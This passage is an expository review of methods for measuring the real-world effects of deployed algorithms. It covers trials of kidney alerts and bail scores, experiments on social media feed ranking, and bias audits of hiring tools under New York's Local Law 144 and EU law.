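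Randomised trials don't need a threshold and can measure effects on people at every level of risk. The effect they measure depends on what the researchers randomise.

If researchers randomise patients, the same doctors see predictions for some patients and not for others. This isolates the effect of showing a prediction, and a single hospital can supply thousands of cases. But showing predictions for some patients can also affect the care of the others, a problem called interference. If alerts teach doctors to spot early signs of illness, patients without alerts benefit too, and the alerts look less useful than they are. If nurses attend to patients with alerts and leave the others waiting, the alerts look more useful than they are.

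Randomising whole hospitals or schools keeps most of these effects within one group, and it includes the effects of training and new routines. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest this design, called a cluster-randomised trial, for models used in intensive care. It needs many more patients because those in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. To allow for this, researchers divide the number of patients by

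1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of patients per hospital and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between hospitals. With 20 hospitals, 500 patients in each and a ρ of 0.02, a trial of 10,000 patients is only about as informative as one that randomises 900 patients individually.

Researchers can also randomise decision-makers, so that a doctor or judge either always has the tool or never does. This stops them from applying what they learn in cases with the tool to cases without it. But a county may have only a few judges, and one unusually strict judge could distort the result.

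A trial with any of these designs may test more than the algorithm. If half the schools get dropout warnings and extra tutors while the other half get neither, researchers can't tell whether the warnings or the tutors caused any difference in dropout rates. A third group of schools, where teachers choose which pupils get the extra tutors, would separate the two effects.

Perdomo and colleagues describe two cluster-randomised trials of early warning systems in American schools. In the first, with 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils, slightly fewer pupils were chronically absent after a year, but the researchers found no effect on suspensions or low grades. The schools had struggled to put the system into practice. The second, a two-year trial in 41 schools, had similar results.

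### Kidney alerts

Hospitals can detect acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, from a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Electronic alerts for this condition are simpler than most prediction models because they report an injury that has already begun. But both depend on doctors acting sooner when they get a warning.

The first randomised trial of alerts for acute kidney injury was at the University of Pennsylvania. Doctors and pharmacists received a page about each of 1,201 patients, while another 1,192 patients had usual care. *A narrative review of the impact of interventions in acute kidney injury* reports no improvement in kidney function, dialysis or deaths. The odds of death were 1.16 times as high with alerts (confidence interval 0.81 to 1.68), so the trial could not rule out a moderate benefit or a considerable harm. Doctors did not refer significantly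 more patients to kidney specialists, and the alerts may have failed because they didn't change treatment.

*For Whom the Bell Tolls* describes how a later analysis of the same trial identified patients who might benefit most, including older people and women. Researchers who look for such groups after a trial often find some by chance, so this result needs to be tested in a new trial. *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle* reports that results differed substantially between the six American hospitals in a later trial.

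The combined evidence is more favourable. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Patients with alerts were no less likely to die, but their kidney injuries were less likely to get worse. Doctors consulted kidney specialists more often and gave patients fewer anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can damage the kidneys. There is therefore some evidence that alerts work if their purpose is to limit kidney damage, but not if it is to save lives.

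### One bail score in two states

After an arrest, an American judge may either release the defendant without payment or require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risk of a missed court date, a new crime and a violent crime. Each jurisdiction then applies its own rules to turn the scores into a recommendation.

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers showed the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) to judges in a randomly chosen half of eligible cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* Judges' decisions matched the PSA's recommendation 69.9 percent of the time when they could not see it and 75.5 percent when they could. Judges imposed cash bail in about a quarter of cases either way, so the PSA had more effect on which defendants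 were given cash bail than on how many were.

Judges can err by releasing someone who then commits a crime, or by demanding bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Nobody can observe the second mistake directly, but randomisation makes it possible to measure a change in how often it happens. Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants without bail when they can't see the PSA, and 140 of the 700 reoffend. When they can see it, they also release 700 of another 1,000 defendants without bail, and 130 reoffend.

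In the group with the PSA, 570 people were released without bail and stayed out of trouble, compared with 560 in the group without it. Random assignment makes the total number of people who would stay out of trouble if released about the same in each group, so about ten fewer of them faced unnecessary bail with the PSA. The PSA therefore prevented about ten mistakes of each kind, even though nobody knows how many of the people who had to pay bail would have reoffended if released without bail.

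In the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of mistakes. They also estimated that automatically following the PSA would have led to worse decisions than the judges made, mainly because it would have imposed unnecessary bail more often. In the trial's final report, Danser, Greiner and colleagues found that the PSA moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations but did not affect new crimes, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

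The same instrument had a larger effect on judges in Utah. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 9,855 first arrests in four counties, where judges decided from written files without a hearing. Judges released 18.3 percent of defendants without bail when they could not see the PSA and 23.6 percent when they could. Two-year rearrest rates, calculated from the paper's figures, were about 16 percent without the PSA and 17 percent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

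In Dane County, the PSA usually recommended harsher treatment than the judge when they disagreed, whereas judges in Utah were usually harsher than the PSA. The effect of showing judges a score depends partly on what they would have done without it, so a trial in one county may not predict the result in another. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the wider research and concluded that tools like the PSA have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

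A study of more than 60,000 people in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, seems more encouraging. After the county adopted the PSA, judges released more people without bail, with no increase in missed court dates or new crimes, according to *Pretrial Reform in Mecklenburg County Leads to Increased Pretrial Release* from Arnold Ventures, which funded the PSA's development. But the county had also trained judges and changed its policies, so the study can't show how much the PSA contributed.

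### What it means to use a model

A trial that compares using a model with not using it does not show what people did with the predictions. In *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) separate three steps: a doctor considers the model's recommendation, the doctor decides whether to follow it, and the hospital carries out the decision or fails to, perhaps because it has no free bed.

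Researchers might compare five policies. One is care without the model. The other four use the model, and they differ in whether doctors always follow its recommendation or sometimes override it, and in whether hospitals carry out every decision or face practical limits. A trial in which doctors may override the model doesn't show what would happen if they always followed it.

Reporting how often doctors override the model isn't enough either, because the effect on patients also depends on which recommendations they override. Suppose a model recommends a drug for 100 patients. The drug lowers the risk of death by 20 percentage points for half of them and does nothing for the rest. If doctors follow 70 of the recommendations and override 30, the drug prevents ten deaths when all the overrides are for patients it wouldn't help, but only four when they are all for patients it would help.

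Agreement with a recommendation is also a poor measure of its influence. In Dane County, judges' decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in about 70 percent of the cases where they hadn't seen it and about three quarters of the cases where they had. Seeing the PSA raised agreement by less than six percentage points, but an auditor who looked only at the cases with the PSA might conclude that judges followed it three quarters of the time.

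Hospital records often leave out the steps between a prediction and the patient's treatment. A log may show that a score appeared on a screen, but not that a doctor read it before deciding. If a patient didn't get the recommended treatment, the record may not show whether the doctor rejected it or the patient refused.

A hospital needs to test a model together with its doctors' overrides, because those doctors will be the ones using it. If doctors override the model for good reasons, a trial that forced them to follow it would make it look worse than it is in practice. If doctors ignore good advice, the hospital may benefit more from training them than from buying a more accurate model.

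### Models that change during a study

Operators often update a model or move its threshold while researchers are still collecting data. This makes ordinary regression discontinuity unreliable, because the same score can mean different things at different times. Suppose a clinic refers anyone with a predicted heart risk of at least 10 percent to a prevention programme. In January Ann scores 11, so the clinic refers her. By June the clinic has updated the model, and Ben, whose health is identical to Ann's, scores 9 and gets no referral.

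*Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues, 2025) proposes calculating what each patient would have scored under every version of the model. Ann and Ben would both have scored 11 under the January version and 9 under the June version, so they are a fair comparison even though only one got a referral. The method also handles a form of interference between patients, which arises because treatment affects earlier patients' outcomes and the clinic uses those outcomes to update the model that scores later patients.

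The researchers tested the method on simulated patients in a programme with room for 30 percent of them. The clinic adjusted the threshold every 100 patients, and it rose from 10 to about 18 percent. They estimated that a referral raised the chance of attending a preventive visit by 24.0 percentage points, close to the true figure of 24.7. The method has not yet been tested in a real clinic, where doctors may ignore the threshold. It also requires the clinic to keep every old version of the model and all the information needed to recalculate each patient's score.

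### Objections to trials

Balcarcel and colleagues acknowledge that trials are often expensive and complicated, and can take several years to plan, run and publish. After two and a half years of randomisation, Dane County began giving judges the PSA in all eligible cases in January 2020, as announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019). The trial's final report, published after this change, found no change in crime or missed court dates.

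Trials can be cheaper when software already decides which cases show an alert and the organisation already records the outcome. Shortening them is harder. For example, an eighth-grader in Wisconsin needs more than four years to graduate, however the trial is designed. Researchers can measure attendance sooner, but pupils who come to school more often may still fail to graduate.

By the time a trial's results arrive, the supplier may have replaced the model. Evaluators can address this by randomising access to whatever version is current, so that the trial tests the model together with its updates. The result then applies to later versions only if the supplier keeps updating the model in much the same way, so a major redesign would need a new trial.

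Some trials are also unethical, because they withhold something that might help. If an organisation can't introduce a tool everywhere at once, it can choose the order of hospitals or schools by lottery and compare the early ones with those still waiting. Every site gets the tool eventually, but the comparison ends when the last one adopts it, which may be too soon to measure an outcome such as graduation. Regression discontinuity doesn't require anyone to give up help they would otherwise receive. But the Wisconsin study shows that even a system with hundreds of thousands of pupils may have too few near the threshold to give a clear answer.

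## Experiments on social media feeds

A social media feed is easier to test in a randomized trial than a dropout warning or a bail score, because software already picks each user's posts and can apply a different rule to a random group. Around the 2020 US election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran several such trials with outside academics. According to UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Meta could not censor the findings, and the lead academics had the final say over the papers. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

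### Three months of chronological feeds

One of these trials, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), compared feeds with and without an algorithm choosing the posts. It included about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to Princeton's public affairs school (Princeton SPIA, 2023). From late September to late December 2020, a random group saw the newest posts first, while the others kept the normal algorithm.

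People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. They also saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, the share of untrustworthy content rose by more than two thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. The chronological feed did not significantly change people's political knowledge, their views on issues or their affective polarisation, which is how much warmer they feel towards their own party than towards the other.

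Two related trials on Facebook had no significant effect on polarisation. One removed reshared posts, and the other cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third.

The chronological feed trial could detect a change in affective polarisation as small as about 0.03 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th to the 51st percentile. It therefore ruled out a large effect from spending three months on a different feed, but not a very small one. The project's leaders suggested that three months may be too short, or that people get political information from too many other places for one feed to matter.

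### Sixty-three emergency changes

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that Meta had changed the algorithm during the experiment. After the election, the company introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" measures to limit false claims of voter fraud. The comparison group therefore had Facebook's ordinary feed for only part of the three months.

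*We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of the changes, using a leaked memo from a congressional investigation. One change demoted posts that Facebook's software judged likely to be hate speech or incitement to violence. If the software was 60 percent confident, the change cut the post's distribution by 60 percent. Another demoted posts containing keywords about voter fraud. Meta withdrew that one on 30 November and others in early December, while the experiment was still running.

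Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 percent lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using another Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24 percent after the election. They argue that Meta's emergency changes may explain much of the difference between the feeds.

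If the two figures were comparable, one could use them to make a rough correction. The algorithmic feed had 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in the chronological feed. If the emergency changes had cut the algorithmic feed's number by 24 percent, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 78, and the difference between the feeds would have been 22 percent instead of 41.

However, Guess and colleagues counted posts by users with at least two reports against them, while Bagchi and colleagues counted links to outlets with poor ratings for accuracy. The experiment also began about 40 days before the election, so the changes can have affected only part of the experiment. Comparing news views before and after an election can't separate the algorithm's effect from changes in what people posted. Bagchi and colleagues think a surge in false claims may have hidden part of the algorithm's effect.

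Jackson reports that the original researchers stood by their methods and results and said they had warned that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. They had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. According to Courthouse News, Wagner told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had publicly announced changes to its algorithm, but that the researchers had not discussed them widely. Meta said it had been open about them. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a later critique, objects that none of the project's original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency changes. Readers could not have learned from a general warning about other ranking systems that the system in the study had changed partway through.

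### What preregistration can't prevent

Guess and colleagues preregistered their experiment, meaning they recorded their plans before running it. Preregistration makes it harder for researchers to pick whichever analysis gives the answer they prefer, but it doesn't restrict what the company does. Randomisation makes the comparison fair, but the comparison is still with whatever algorithm the company ran at the time.

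Suppose untrustworthy posts make up 10 percent of a chronological feed, 12 percent of the ordinary algorithmic feed and 6 percent of the emergency version. If a 90-day trial covers 40 days of the ordinary version and 50 days of the emergency one, the algorithmic feed averages 8.7 percent. The trial would correctly find that the algorithm reduced untrustworthy content over those 90 days, but a reader who applied this finding to the ordinary version would be wrong, because that version increased it.

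If researchers know when each change happened, they can analyse the periods separately, but Bagchi and colleagues say the public still doesn't know the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes. A company could also keep a third group on the old algorithm, though in 2020 this would have left those users with less protection against false claims about the election. Bagchi and colleagues also warn that a company could improve its algorithm while researchers are studying it, much as Volkswagen's software turned up the emissions controls during tests. They don't claim this was Meta's motive.

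### Experiments without the platform's help

Researchers can avoid depending on a platform by changing the feed on the user's own computer. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this with a browser extension that reordered posts on X in their study *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. *Science* published the study in 2025 (Stanford University, 2025).

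The extension sent each post to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence. A post with at least four counted as hostile. After three days with normal feeds, the extension moved hostile posts down for some participants and added extra ones for others, in both cases for a week. Each group had its own control group with an unchanged feed.

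The experiment was completed by 1,256 people in the summer of 2024. On a scale from 0 to 100, those who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group (95 percent confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). Those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs (0.2 to 4.8). Both intervals only just exclude zero, but chance is a less likely explanation because the two effects went in opposite directions. The survey came the day after the experiment ended, so it doesn't show how long the change lasted. People also reported less anger and sadness while using the less hostile feed, but this effect was no longer significant in the final survey.

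Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tried a similar method for longer. From September 2024 to February 2025, 9,386 people used an extension that worked on Facebook, X and Reddit. A control group kept its normal feeds, and the others each got one of five new ranking systems:

- One moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion and reasoning.
- One did the same and also moved down insults and outrage.
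- One replaced political posts with posts that challenged stereotypes about the parties.
- One replaced them with political posts that a language model expected supporters of both parties to value.
- One added news from 95 credible outlets.

Averaged over all five systems, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues found no effect on support for political violence, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Three of the ten main outcomes the researchers had chosen in advance changed significantly. With ten tests at the 5 percent level, one false positive would be unsurprising, and the evidence for the fall in polarisation is weaker than the evidence for the other two changes.

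The system that added news reduced polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations, the largest effect of the five. But its stated purpose was to improve people's knowledge of the news, and it had no significant effect on that.

Without the platforms' cooperation, Stray and colleagues could not change the feeds on people's phones, where most social media use takes place. They also had to recruit participants themselves. They had budgeted $20 for each person who installed the extension, but recruiting through advertisements cost $50 to $90, according to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update*, so they turned to market research companies instead.

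### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) didn't need an extension to change the feeds, because X lets users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users to keep to a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76 percent had used the algorithmic feed and 24 percent the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of both turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

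Turning the algorithm on moved people's opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, people were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Turning it off had no significant effect on these opinions, although three times as many people took part in that comparison. Neither change altered affective polarisation or which party people supported.

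The accounts people follow may explain the difference. X's algorithm showed more conservative posts than the chronological feed did, and people who switched to it began following more conservative activists. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so someone who later turns the algorithm off still sees those activists' posts. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this also explains the Meta result, because Facebook's users had used its algorithm for years before researchers turned it off.

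Another explanation is that people who choose a chronological feed differ from other users. They were slightly older and better educated. The researchers adjusted for such differences but could not rule out differences in personality. Testing this explanation on Facebook would require introducing the algorithm to people who had never used it, and few such users exist.

### Engagement and what users want

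If a feed is meant to show people posts they want to see, engagement is a proxy for what they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this proxy on Twitter (now X). In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for each of 806 users and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet, including whether the user wanted to see more like it.

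Users rated the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the newest tweets, and rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower. Earlier experiments inside Twitter had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the platform, so it did well on a measure of engagement but did little to give users what they said they wanted. The tweets it chose also expressed more anger and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents.

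Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed made up of the ten tweets each user rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own party, but about as much towards the other party. A feed that gives people what they ask for could therefore do little to reduce polarisation. But the simulated feed drew on only about 20 tweets per person, and a platform with more posts to choose from might find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome.

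Asking users about single tweets also leaves out the effect of the whole feed. A person might want to see each of ten posts about a war but not all ten in a row. The algorithm also influenced which newest tweets users saw, since it had helped them decide whom to follow.

*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* describes an eight-week experiment on the social network Bluesky, in which William Brady and colleagues randomly gave 2,000 Americans one of three feeds. One ranked posts by engagement, one was chronological, and one was redesigned to give less weight to politically extreme users. Northwestern University (2026) reports that the engagement feed amplified hostile political content, and that the redesigned feed reduced this without making people enjoy the platform less. Before the study began, a referee quoted in its *Peer Review File*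 warned that participants, unlike ordinary users, would be using new, anonymous accounts without their friends or family.

### Why the results differ

All these experiments found that ranking changes what people see, and none found a large change in how they feel about the two parties. The results disagree less than their headlines suggest, because the average effect that Stray and colleagues found, 0.027 standard deviations, is small enough that the Meta experiment could easily have missed it.

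The studies also changed the feeds in different ways. Piccardi and colleagues cut people's exposure to hostile political posts by 91 percent and left most other posts alone. A chronological feed changes the whole feed at once. On Facebook it reduced incivility but increased untrustworthy content, and these changes may have had opposite effects on polarisation. On average, 32 percent of the posts that participants in the X study saw were about political or social issues, partly because the researchers had excluded people whose feeds contained little politics.

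Finally, some attitudes change more easily than others. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm affected opinions about events in the news but not feelings about the parties, which people may have held for decades. The Meta study also measured views on issues, but only after turning the algorithm off, and turning off X's algorithm didn't change opinions either.

### When everyone's feed changes

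In each of these experiments, nearly everyone else on the platform kept their usual feed. Iyer notes that people in the Meta study's chronological group still saw posts from friends who had algorithmic feeds. Writers and politicians had no reason to change what they posted, because the experiment hardly affected the size of their audience. What one person sees depends on other people's feeds, which is a form of interference.

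Suppose hostile posts make up 30 of every 100 in a feed ranked by engagement. Moving one user to a chronological feed reduces this to 20. But a chronological feed gives more space to people who post often. If everyone had one, people who wanted attention would post more, and the angriest might increase their output the most. The table gives the number of hostile posts per 100 that a user would see in each case:

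| | Everyone else has the engagement feed | Everyone else has the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| User with the engagement feed | 30 | 50 |
| User with the chronological feed | 20 | 35 |

A small trial shows 20 hostile posts with the chronological feed and 30 with the existing feed, a reduction of ten. But switching everyone to the chronological feed raises the number from 30 to 35. Adding more users to the trial would not reveal this increase. If half of all users had each feed, and posting habits were midway between the two columns, the trial would show 27.5 hostile posts with the chronological feed and 40 with the existing feed, so the apparent reduction would grow to 12.5.

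The effect of full deployment could also be larger than a trial suggests. Stray and colleagues expect this for their ranking systems, because less polarised people share fewer polarising posts and writers would adapt to a feed that rewards constructive posts. They acknowledge that their experiment can't measure such effects. As in the theory of performativity, deploying the new ranking system everywhere would change the data, in this case the posts available to rank.

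### Randomising communities or creators

Randomising whole communities can capture these effects. A platform can divide its users into groups whose members mostly interact with one another, such as the people of one town, and change the feed for everyone in half of the groups. Friends then get the same version of the feed, and local writers have an audience whose feeds have changed too.

This takes far more people. A trial that randomises individuals needs about 17,400 in each group, or 34,800 in all, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.03 standard deviations. A survey before the trial can reduce the number. If a platform instead randomises communities of 5,000 people, and differences between communities account for just 1 percent of the variation in attitudes, the formula for cluster-randomised trials multiplies the requirement by

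1 + (5,000 − 1) × 0.01 ≈ 51

The trial would then need about 1.8 million people in some 355 communities, and the researchers would have to survey every person. If they instead surveyed only 100 people in each community, while still changing everyone's feed, the multiplier would fall to about 2. They would then need to survey about 69,000 people, but in about 690 communities.

Communities also overlap, so if a third of the posts people see come from outside their community, the trial still misses part of the effect. Researchers would also learn little from it about national politicians, who write for every community at once.

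To study how writers respond, a platform can randomise the writers instead. It might give civil posts a wider audience for a random half of its writers and count how many hostile posts each half writes. A few writers post far more than the rest, which makes a change in the average hard to detect. If writers produce ten hostile posts a month on average, with a standard deviation of 50, detecting a fall of one post takes about 39,200 writers in each group.

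Creators also compete for the same readers. Suppose creators offered the reward cut their hostile posts from ten to eight, while the others lose readers and go from ten hostile posts to eleven to win them back. The trial would show a difference of three posts, although the rewarded creators cut only two.

A platform can measure such spillovers by varying the share of users in each community who get the new feed, for example none in some communities, half in others and everyone in the rest. If people who kept the old feed see more hostile posts where half their neighbours have the new one than where no one does, the cause is their neighbours' feeds. This design needs more communities, because each comparison uses only some of them. It also needs control over the feeds of entire communities, which a browser extension used by a few thousand volunteers can't provide.

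## Legally required audits, official investigations and surveys of auditors

Researchers can change a social media feed from a volunteer's own computer, but they can't change the software an employer or government agency runs on its own systems. A law can require such organisations to give an auditor access. New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, covers software that employers use to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. Since July 2023, an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool at least ten working days before using it.

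### What New York's bias audit computes

The rules are set out in the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021). The auditor works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants that the tool puts forward. Dividing a group's rate by that of the most selected group gives its impact ratio. In the city's own example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women, so the ratio for women is

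(555 / 1,181) / (667 / 1,390) = 0.470 / 0.480 ≈ 0.98

The auditor repeats this for racial groups and for combinations of race and sex. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. New York's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

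Ratios for small groups are unreliable. In the same example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, a selection rate 0.79 times that of White men. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, but must still publish the group's size and selection rate.

When a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, even if the employer uses a much higher cut-off. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The audit's ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview.

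None of the required calculations measure whether the tool picks good workers. Software that chose applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1 for every large group. To check whether a tool leads to better hires, an employer would have to measure job performance, which it could do only for the applicants it hired.

### What employers published

Wright and colleagues (*Null Compliance*, 2024) had 155 students act as job seekers and look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Employers without these documents had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different legal duties. Some employers may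 also have emailed their notices, which the students couldn't see.

Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while an audit that reveals a disparity could lead to a far more expensive discrimination case. Published audits may therefore come mostly from employers with good results.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, and 53 percent of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This can be true even though 96 percent of the ratios in the earlier study were above 0.8. That study's 13 distinct reports contained 386 ratios, so the remaining 4 percent comes to about 15 low ratios, or more than one per report on average.

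Missing data make the ratios less certain. In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and left those applicants out. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.90, and the audit leaves out another 20 people whose sex is unknown. If all 20 were women whom the tool rejected, the true ratio would be 0.75. Under similar worst-case assumptions, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that the true ratio could have been below 0.8 in 70 percent of cases. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, it could have been below 0.8 in 28 percent. Both percentages are limits on what the data allow and don't estimate how many tools are biased.

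Vendors can also pool records from several employers that use the same tool. An employer may then publish an audit based almost entirely on other companies' applicants, although those companies may have used different cut-offs. When there are too few real records, the rules allow test data. In at least one audit, the test scores came from a random number generator, so the results did not measure how the tool treats people.

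One auditor declared that tools "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

### The state's review of enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. But a job applicant who sees no notice can't easily tell whether an employer is using a tool the law covers.

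In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief financial auditor, called this enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the department and the state's auditors examined the same 32 companies, the department found one problem and the auditors found at least 17, according to Langley's *NYC Local Law 144* (2026). This suggests that the department missed problems even when it looked for them.

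Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department promised to adopt most of the recommendations. They work for DCI Consulting, one of the firms that employers hire for these audits. DCI could get more business if the city enforces the law more strictly.

Better enforcement would produce more audits but would not change the required calculation. Cen and Alur point out that the rules leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

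### Hiring tools that look fair on average

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a calculation across many jobs can hide. The study used records of about 4.2 million job applications from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games. The company's software scored 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Overall, it recommended 52.5 percent of applications from Black people and 58.3 percent of those from White people, a ratio of 0.90.

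The researchers then calculated the ratio for each position separately. They counted a position as having an adverse impact on a group if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. About 11 percent of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and 5 percent on Asian applicants. These positions received 26 percent of applications from Black people and 15 percent from Asian people. If the tool had recommended applicants from both groups at the rate of the most selected group for each of these positions, about 41,000 more applications would have gone forward.

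Bana, one of the researchers, explains the pattern in Dunham (2026), *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, with a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. Suppose a tool recommends 70 of 100 Black applicants for a warehouse job and 30 of 100 for a finance job, and recommends 50 of 100 White applicants for each. Across both jobs, it recommends half of each group, so the ratio of the Black recommendation rate to the White rate is 1. For the finance job alone, the ratio is 0.6.

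Thirty-one percent of Black applicants applied to positions with an adverse impact on them. The press account gives 26 percent, which is the share of applications, not applicants. Its headline is also misleading, because the tool had not passed an audit under New York's law, which took effect after the records end in December 2022. The tool had looked fair in the company's own earlier analysis, which combined all the positions. New York's audits could hide adverse impact in the same way, because the city's example combines applicants to several employers.

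An adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. For each position, pymetrics had trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in its database by how they played the games. A recommendation therefore means that an applicant plays the games like current staff, which is a proxy for being good at the job. The researchers had no data on how well people did their jobs, so the study doesn't show whether the proxy is a good one.

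Audits of single employers would also miss people whom the same vendor's software rejects everywhere they apply. Among applicants to ten positions, 4 percent received no recommendations, more than if the decisions had been independent.

Even within one organisation, an audit that looks only at who was hired can miss differences in shortlisting. Women made up 51.5 percent of the people registered with Barcelona's public employment agency and 49.8 percent of those hired, a gap that was not statistically significant. But *Applied and Filtered* (2026) found an impact ratio of 0.79 in shortlisting for mid-salary jobs and 0.76 for full-time jobs.

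### European audits and data access

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the platform has met its duties under the Act, such as assessing the risks its recommendation algorithms pose to children or elections. For each duty, the auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one. The platform must publish the report and say how it will respond to any recommendations from the auditor.

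The Act limits ties between auditors and platforms. A firm cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee cannot depend on the result. But the platform still chooses and pays its auditor. The first reports appeared in late 2024, mostly from large accounting firms. The audits cover legal duties, so a positive opinion may mean only that a platform assessed its risks properly. It doesn't show that the platform's recommendations give people what they want.

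The Act also gives researchers the right to request data that is already public on a platform, such as posts and view counts. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have also been able to request internal data to study risks to society. This could let them test a platform's claims without relying on the auditor it hired.

In December 2025, the European Commission fined X 120 million euros, the first fine under the Digital Services Act. The fine was partly about data access, because the Commission found that X's terms of service banned researchers from collecting public data themselves and that its process for requesting data put unnecessary obstacles in their way. The rest concerned X's paid checkmarks, which the Commission considered deceptive, and its library of advertisements. The Commission had opened its investigation in December 2023, before the first audit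 reports existed.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, including hiring tools, to test that the systems perform consistently for their intended purpose and to monitor them after release. For most uses, though, providers do this check themselves, with no outside auditor. The law also allows "purpose" to be read narrowly. If a provider describes its tool as ranking applicants by their similarity to current staff, the tool could meet that description without improving an employer's hiring.

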